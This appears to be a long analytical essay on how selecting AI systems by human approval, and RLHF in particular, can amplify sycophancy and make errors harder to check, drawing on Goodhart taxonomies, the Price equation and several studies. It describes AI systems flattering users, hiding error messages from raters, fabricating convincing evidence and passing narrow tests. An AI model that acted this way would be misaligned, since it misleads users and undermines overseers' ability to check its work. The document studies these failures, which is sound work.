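Even if each developer has a fixed budget, the correlation across the market need not be negative, because budgets differ. Suppose each developer divides its whole budget between *R* and *A*. If all budgets are equal, raising one quality by a point lowers the other by a point, and the correlation is −1. If some developers have far more money and talent than others, their systems will tend to be better in both respects, and the correlation can be positive. For it to fall below −0.625, the standard deviation of the difference between the two amounts would have to be a little more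 than twice that of their total. That is more plausible for ten versions of one product, built by one team on one budget, than for products from ten companies of different sizes.

Admissions of doubt could also make the correlation negative. Suppose an assistant knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and would guess 5 of the other 20 correctly. One version guesses, and gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Another says "I don't know" to those 20 questions, and gives 80 right answers and no wrong ones. Users who notice a fifth of all errors will notice 3 from the first version, but they will see the second fail to answer 20 times. The cautious version never misleads anyone, but it looks much less capable. Whether it is more reliable depends on the work: a missing deadline in a letter is usually a smaller problem than a wrong one, while in a trivia quiz the guesses would do no harm. Not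 every kind of caution will put users off, since words such as "maybe" did not make the AI persuaders that Liu and colleagues tested measurably less persuasive.

### The general rule

The model's results follow from a rule in evolutionary biology, the Price equation, named after George Price, who worked as a chemist and a science journalist before turning to evolution. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it splits any change in a population's average into two parts. For reliability, it reads

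change in average *R* = Cov(*w*, *R*) + E(*w*Δ*R*)

Here *w* is a system's fitness, meaning its share of the population afterwards divided by its share before, and Δ*R* is the change in *R* within the system itself. The covariance is the effect of selection. The last term, the average of *w* times Δ*R*, covers everything else.

The office with two drafting assistants starts by using a 90% reliable assistant and an 85% reliable one equally, for an average reliability of 87.5%. It then keeps only the second, which gives the first a fitness of 0 and the second a fitness of 2. The covariance is −2.5 points, which is the fall from 87.5% to 85%. Suppose the developer then updates the second assistant, and its reliability rises to 92%. The second term is +7 points, and the total change is +4.5. Anyone who looked only at the total would see reliability improving and might credit the office's method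 of choosing, which lowered reliability by 2.5 points.

The equation holds for any trait, including those that nobody meant to select. When candidates' traits follow bell curves and users keep the candidate with the highest score, the average of each trait shifts in the direction of its covariance with the score. For example, if longer letters inspire more confidence, letters get longer. A theorem about sycophancy in models trained on human preferences has the same form.

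Some critics regard the equation as empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that you win a match by scoring more goals than the other team. He agrees that the equation is true by definition and that prediction requires a model with further assumptions, but he thinks it is useful because it defines selection in general. For a deployment gate, it shows that the quantity to estimate is the covariance between how reliable systems are and whether they survive.

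### Four ways a score can fail

The model covers only some of the ways choosing by a score can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, which often occur together.

The first half of the model shows regressional failure. A score that measures the goal imperfectly also measures something else, so the highest scorers are high in both. This failure affects every gate whose score contains any error, including a pilot survey that everyone answers honestly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because people who know how noisy the score is can discount the score, as the users who knew the slope of 0.5 did.

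In extremal failure, the score tracks the goal among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a model:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

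Among the model's ordinary outputs, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability. But the worst output gets the highest score, and it is so rare that it hardly affects the correlation. An output picked at random has an average acceptability of 0.74. If someone draws ten outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the average rises to 0.81, because the worst output is seldom among the ten. With 100 draws, the worst output turns up 87% of the time, and the average falls to 0.47. This failure is most likely at gates that search a very large number of options, such as training against a reward model, and a small pilot would not reveal it.

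The shape of users' errors matters for the same reason. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a score equal to the true goal plus an independent error. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps helping, though with diminishing returns. But errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the error's tail is heavier than the goal's, the highest scores mostly come from huge errors, and past a certain point stricter selection makes the chosen candidates worse. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top 49% of candidates when the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the case where the goal has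 the heavier tail as benign, since selection remains useful.

So the model's finding of no decline when *R* and *A* are independent needs a qualification. Independence guarantees that the winner is, on average, at least as reliable as a random candidate, since extra reliability can only raise a candidate's score. But the highest scorer of 100 candidates is not necessarily more reliable, on average, than the highest scorer of 10. If users occasionally misjudge a system wildly, perhaps after one spectacular demonstration, a wider search could lose most of the reliability that a narrower one gained.

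Causal failure occurs when someone changes the score, or something that feeds into it, without changing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model could learn to reward length. Training would then produce longer answers that are no more informative. The same thing can happen in an A/B test of presentation. Among systems that nobody has altered to score well, the reliable ones may tend to cite sources. If users learn to trust citations as a result, a developer who adds citations to an unreliable system will raise its ratings without making it more reliable.

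Adversarial failure involves another party who has their own aims and knows how the choice will be made. It is a danger at customer sign-off and renewal, where the vendor often knows what the customer will look at. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

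A vendor could also exploit a customer's errors without touching the test. Suppose the vendor wants the customer to choose systems that are cheap to run, and offers cheap systems with a flaw the customer is likely to mistake for quality. The customer keeps the highest scorers, which are disproportionately systems with that flaw, and so ends up with the cheap ones. The system itself could also exploit the customer's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its results might not hold for models able to manipulate their reward model deliberately, which the models it studied were too weak to do.

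### Repeated attempts

Many gates set a pass mark instead of choosing a single winner, and let a system that fails try again. Suppose a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each trial by luck. Its chance of failing 20 independent trials in a row is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of passing at least once.

Allowing repeated attempts can lower the share of approved systems that are good, even if each trial stays equally strict. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are good and have an 80% chance of passing any one trial, while the other 80 are bad and have a 5% chance. After one trial each, 16 good systems and 4 bad ones have passed, so 80% of those approved are good. If every candidate may try up to 20 times, all 20 good systems pass, along with about 51 bad ones, and only 28% of those approved are good.

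The same thing happens when a developer runs many trials and reports the best. In the model, ten separate trials of one system would differ only by noise, and the highest confidence score would be about 0.5 above the system's average, with no change in reliability or appearance. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes this in research, where people try many settings and publish the highest benchmark score. Competition encourages more attempts, and AI makes each one easier to run.

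Real attempts are rarely independent. If the same staff judge the same system on the same tasks each month, their verdicts will be similar, and 20 trials will let through fewer bad systems than calculated. If the developer learns from each rejection what users disliked, later attempts have a better chance than the first. The resulting changes may make the system more reliable, or may only make its errors harder to notice.

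### What to measure before applying the model

The weights of 0.5 and 0.8 are illustrative, and the model can't predict how a real gate will behave until someone replaces them with measurements. The most important measurement is the correlation between confidence and reliability across the candidates, which is 0.5 in the first case and −0.09 in the second. Estimating it requires testing every candidate against the truth, including those that users rejected. A pilot of a single product, such as the UK's Copilot trial, can't provide this estimate however many people take part, because it shows how much users trust that product, not whether they trust more reliable products more.

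An organisation also needs to know how much the candidates differ in reliability. If the standard deviation is 4 points, choosing well among ten candidates raises reliability by several points. If the standard deviation is half a point, all the candidates are about equally good, and any divergence or decline will be small. The organisation also needs to know the number of candidates and attempts, including versions the developer discarded before anyone outside saw them.

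These figures give the expected result of the present gate. To predict how that result would change, we need separate estimates of how much weight users put on reliability and on appearance, and of how the two are related. A weak correlation between confidence and reliability might mean that users can't spot errors, or that developers are sacrificing accuracy for polish. Training users to check outputs would address the first problem directly, but might not stop the second.

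In the model's first case, the correlation between confidence and reliability is 0.5 among all candidates but only 0.23 among the tenth that users trust most, because those systems differ so little in confidence. An organisation that studied only approved systems would therefore underestimate its users' judgement. Data from before a gate existed can lead to an overestimate, because developers had no reason yet to aim at the score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide. It also notes that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make results worse.

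## How training on human preferences produces answers that are harder to check

The office in the earlier example chose once between two assistants. RLHF trains a model on many thousands of similar choices, in which raters pick the better of two answers. If raters also reward qualities other than correctness, training will increase those qualities too, and some of them make errors harder to notice.

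### What comparisons reward besides correctness

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such qualities in hh-rlhf, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. They labelled the answers with features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raises an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features are equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences raised that chance, and was consistently one of the best predictors of what people preferred. Truthfulness also raised it, so the data rewarded both agreement and reliability.

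Assertiveness, by contrast, changes what raters notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used instructions to make models answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors that paid online raters reported with those that experts found. The raters missed some factual errors and inconsistencies in all kinds of answers, but they missed a larger share in assertive answers and a smaller share in unassertive ones. They also overlooked complexity as a sign of quality. Experts found fewer factual errors in more complex answers, while the raters' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with complexity.

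Making the models less assertive raised the share of answers marked down as refusals from 3.5% to 24%. A developer who trains a model to sound less sure may therefore get one that answers fewer questions.

Both analyses date from 2023, and later work has found that raters do favour agreement, but only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that preferred answers in four datasets were sycophantic slightly more often than rejected ones. It also reports a new analysis of three datasets, including hh-rlhf and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The grader considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A measure that counts all agreement alike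 will therefore exaggerate how much raters reward flattery.

These studies show that raters reward agreement and are more easily misled by assertive answers, but not how much a model trained on their ratings will change as a result. That depends on whether, and how much, training amplifies a small bias in the ratings.

### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works this out mathematically for users who are wrong. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. The model can agree (*A* = 1) or correct the user (*A* = 0).

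The first step is to turn raters' choices into rewards. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards, according to a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Under that formula, if raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability *P*, then

reward for agreeing − reward for correcting = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When there are many possible answers of each kind, the average gap is this logarithm averaged over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

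Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction, because the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average reward advantage is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so corrections get the higher reward on average.

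The second step is training. In the standard set-up, training raises the model's expected reward but penalises it for moving too far from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. A number *β* sets how strongly training pursues reward. If training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is

new probability = old probability × *e*^(*βr*) / *Z*

where *r* is the answer's reward and *Z* is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over the base model's answers. It follows that

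change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, *e*^(*βr*)) / *Z*

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with *e*^(*βr*)/*Z* as an answer's fitness. Sycophancy grows if the base model's answers that agree with the user tend to have higher exponentiated rewards than its other answers.

Suppose the base model agrees with the mistaken user 20% of the time, the reward is 0 for correcting and ln 1.5 (about 0.41) for agreeing, and *β* is 5. Then *e*^(*βr*) is 1 for correcting and 1.5⁵, or 7.59, for agreeing. *Z* is 0.2 × 7.59 + 0.8 = 2.318, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.59 − 1) = 1.054. The rate of agreement rises by 45.5 percentage points (1.054/2.318), to 65.5%.

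| Training strength *β* | Agreement, if the base model agrees 20% of the time | Agreement, if the base model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

Raters who prefer agreement only 60% of the time can therefore produce a model that agrees 94% of the time. In the right-hand column, a base model that almost always corrects the user changes much less at first, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Sycophancy is therefore most likely to grow on questions where the base model is unsure.

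Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing *N* answers from the base model and showing the user the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar law for this method, known as best-of-*N*:

change in the rate of agreement = *N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1))

Here *U* is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given one. If the 20% of answers that agree are also the 20% with the highest rewards, the user sees an agreeing answer 67% of the time when *N* is 5 and 89% when *N* is 10. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage in reward does as much harm as a large one.

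More optimisation can reduce sycophancy. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, gets 3. Corrections average 0.3, so weak training (*β* = 0.5) makes the model more agreeable. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest rewards. When *β* is 1, the average of *e*^(*βr*) is 2.91 for corrections and 2.72 for agreement, so training makes the model less agreeable than it was at the start. The average reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is weak.

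### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured real reward gaps using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

Agreement received a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the other 60–70%, correction generally received the higher reward, so these reward models were right more often than not.

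When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-*N* selection to another model's answers, sycophancy rose with *N* on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as the reward gaps predicted. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Agreeing with a mistaken user is an error, so best-of-*N* selection for higher reward made answers to the first group of prompts less accurate, which is evidence for decline. Selection helped on the second group. The comparison before and after RLHF also points to decline, but only for one small model on questions of this kind, and a model can become more sycophantic while improving at other tasks.

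Style may account for some of the gap. The supportive and factual responses came from different instructions, and the reward models may have scored the supportive ones higher for their encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and developers of leading products may use much larger ones.

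Sycophancy may also depend on who rates the answers. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, and a rater is most likely to share that belief when the rater is the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgements. They did not test this, but it is relevant to products that learn from their users' thumbs-up ratings.

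### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever the model agrees with a user who is wrong. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt is

*λ* = max{0, (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) among the base model's agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among its correcting answers. In the example with two answers, *m*₁ is 1.5^*β* and *m*₀ is 1, so the penalty is ln 1.5, or 0.41. That cancels the raters' bias exactly, and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time however strong the training.

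Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty makes the model less likely to agree with the user and more likely to correct them, but it doesn't change how likely one correction is relative to another. So if raters preferred the clearer of two corrections, the model still learns to be clear.

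Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts. Either version needs a detector for responses that agree with the user, which is difficult to build when people imply their views instead of stating them. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers must also know which users are wrong, which is possible for a set of factual questions but not for most requests that people bring to an assistant.

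Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-*N* answers less sycophantic. It remains untested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a model's other qualities than a cruder one. Even if the penalty works, it leaves the base model's sycophancy in place and does not address assertiveness, which would need a separate detector.

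### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can reward the wrong behaviour even if they have no bias towards agreement. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who want the right things but can't see everything a system does. Users are often in this position when an assistant searches the web or runs commands in the background and they see only a summary or a log.

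In their model, a rater reads the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the log that suggests the better outcome. RLHF then trains the system to maximise the value that raters infer from the log, which can differ from the true value. Raters may overestimate how well the system did in some cases and underestimate it in others, and Lang and colleagues average these two errors separately. They use them to define two ways in which a system can go wrong, each relative to some reference system:

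- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the system's results more than they do the reference system's, and the system looks better to them as a result of its behaviour overall.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the system's results less, but its true results are worse.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that must install software called CUDA. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an added command that discards error messages. The following numbers are invented for illustration. The installation works half the time, and a success is worth 10 to the user. A failure is worth −5 if the error message is visible and −8 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping is worth 0.

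Attempting the installation with normal logging has a true value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and hiding errors has a true value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. But a rater who sees no message about CUDA can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, the empty log looks worth 0.25 × −8 = −2. Hiding errors then looks worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, more than the 2.5 for honest logging, so the agent will learn from training to hide its errors. Raters would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5% for honest logging to look better.

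Overjustification arises when raters are too suspicious. In the second example, an agent must install NumPy, a Python library. By default, the log shows nothing when the installation works and an error message when it fails. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves success but that the user would rather not read. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time, a success is worth 10 with the default log and 8 with the long one, a failure is worth −5, and skipping is again worth 0. Raters judge an empty log by how likely they think it is that the installation worked.

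| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if raters trust an empty log 60% | Apparent value if raters trust an empty log 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the default log | 8.5 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Installs with the long log | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 6 | 9 |

If raters trust an empty log 60%, training teaches the agent to produce the long log. These raters know exactly what happened, but the user is worse off than with the default log. If raters trust an empty log 90%, training teaches the agent to do nothing, because that guarantees an empty log. No level of trust in this example makes the best behaviour look best, because skipping the installation always looks at least as good as a default installation that might fail.

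Lang and colleagues studied the case where each outcome always produces the same log. They proved that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour would not have looked best to raters, then the behaviour it settles on must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem compares the trained system with the best possible one, not with the system before training, so it explains how divergence can arise but does not show that training causes decline. Overjustification does not involve overstatement, because it makes raters' estimates more accurate.

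One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm a description of what raters believe when they see each log. Lang and colleagues simulated the two examples with artificial raters and tested four cases in which ordinary RLHF failed. The adjusted version found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. When the agent installs CUDA successfully, raters see the same log whether or not it was set to hide errors, so the algorithm can't learn from their choices how much they would mind that setting. In real use, raters' beliefs would also vary, and nobody would know them precisely.

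### An experiment with too little time to check

Raters can also have all the evidence they need and too little time to use it. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of RLHF in this situation with two kinds of task. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and gave an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage, but had only 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators could run the program on their own tests, and had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked.

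The evaluators were more careful than typical users. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after dropping 10 inaccurate candidates, particularly those who went along with the model's arguments. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with Python experience. All earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

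To train on the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they gave a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
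|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape models. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it isolates how convincing the errors were. With the general reward, evaluators noticed about 53% of these errors before RLHF and about 30% after, counting an unsure verdict as noticing.

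The evaluators got worse even though they kept trying. They used the full 3 minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes invented evidence unrelated to its answer, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the evidence it invented was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

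After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first. For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original model's error.

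Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, which meant giving the right answer to reading questions and passing all the tests for programs. They had people evaluate these models on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved grew much less than under the original rewards. On reading questions, training had rewarded only the answer, so the model's explanations were not very convincing and often left evaluators unsure. A deployment decision based on their approval could have rejected the more accurate model.

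### What the experiment can still support

The main experiment has serious flaws, at least in the reading task. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check its answer, so training could reward little except sounding right.

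When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original models' accuracy on two-choice questions was close to chance, at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passage accounted for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so some of the original result may have depended on the older model or its instructions.

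Wen and colleagues responded that the limits were deliberate, because real raters have limited information too. This is a reasonable defence of cutting the passages for the reward model, since a rater with three minutes can't read a long passage closely, and Lang and colleagues' work shows why such limits matter. It is a weaker defence of cutting them for the model being trained, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let that model read the full text.

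The flaws don't change the fact that evaluators who had the whole passage still approved many more wrong answers after RLHF. The experiment remains evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge when a reward carries almost no information about the truth, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The corrected run is evidence against a decline in accuracy when the reward model can see the relevant text. It doesn't show whether the divergence also disappears, because Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, and approval might have risen by more than the 23 points that accuracy did.

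The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not rerun that experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward was also more informative than in the reading task, because passing two simple tests is some evidence that a program works. Evaluators became better calibrated when a program had to pass every test to earn a reward, which suggests that the narrowness of the original reward mattered.

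*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language instead of wrong answers. It compared models before and after RLHF on four kinds: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. All four kinds also became much more common in a test with a marketplace setting. This fits the idea that training on approval makes answers seem more reliable by making them harder to check, since users can find few clear errors in vague or selectively true statements. But a response can contain empty rhetoric and still give the right answer, so these measures alone can't show that the models became less reliable.

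## Whether users prefer agreeable assistants to accurate ones

People paid to compare answers to other people's questions favour agreement only slightly. Users who bring their own problems to an assistant may care about agreement more, and most deployment gates record these users' approval. In experiments, users generally prefer an assistant that agrees with them about as much as current products do over one that agrees less, but they rarely prefer one that agrees more. Few of these experiments measured accuracy and approval on the same task, so they provide better evidence about how users respond to agreement than about how they respond to accuracy.

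### Advice on personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first reports that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. When the researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

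Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested how people respond to such advice. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply, which either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour, about as often as leading products do, or disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

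| Rating | Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
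| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval and trust rose in every experiment. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

Participants in the imagined disputes placed more trust in the adviser that contradicted the forum's verdict, which supports the claim of overstatement. But that verdict is only a vote, and the live chat had no verdict. Some participants had presumably behaved well in their own conflicts, so they had good reason to rate an assistant that disapproved of them lower. The experiments also had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

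In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three unlabelled assistants, all based on GPT-4o and given the same instructions about tone. One actively affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the assistant that affirmed their views, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

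People who chose the agreeable assistant were more likely to say they did so because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising the user's strengths (0.73). Its lead for practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. So many users may want agreement without mistaking it for better information, but a deployment test that records only which assistant they prefer would not show whether they had made that mistake.

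The preference also persisted with repeated use. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants held 12 conversations with one of three assistants, and the rest held none. Many topics involved doubtful behaviour, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the other two did, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed, a feeling that grew more slowly among users of the neutral assistant.

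Nobody told the study's participants which advice had been good, so they had little reason to revise their trust. A longer pilot would therefore not necessarily make agreement less appealing.

### An assistant that holds its position

The fullest comparison of accuracy with approval comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, whose four personas all used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers instructed one persona to put accuracy before agreement, and called it "objective". They told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth, the baseline, no special instructions. They then tested all four on standard questions, with these results:

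| Persona | Right on neutral questions | Right after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 20% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 59% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 72% |

The first two columns use different sets of questions, so they can't be compared. Within each column, the personas answered about equally well when nobody pushed them, but differed greatly when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

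Next, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective persona lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the baseline on any of these. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed small differences.

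Users' ratings thus did not distinguish a persona that ended up right 59.6% of the time from one that ended up right 8.7% of the time. But the participants never saw those errors. They discussed policy proposals, which have no correct answers to check against, so they could not catch the strongly sycophantic persona abandoning a fact. The result shows how users judge a system on tasks that don't expose its weakness, not that they would knowingly accept wrong answers in exchange for agreement.

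Participants may also have rated the objective persona lower because of its manner. It was instructed to remain respectful, but the researchers did not vary warmth separately from agreement. Another possible reason is that it more often reduced participants' confidence in their opinion, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline.

People seem to enjoy agreement in political conversations too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots validated them, and the researchers concluded that people have a "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic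 AI.

### When users want the right answer

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* covers a much wider range of tasks. Its 1,510 US participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, splitting money between savings and shares, or deciding how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and in about two-thirds of cases they then chatted with an AI for a few minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary products, and the other had the same instructions plus one to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

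Both versions were sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised, and the other version did so in 77%.

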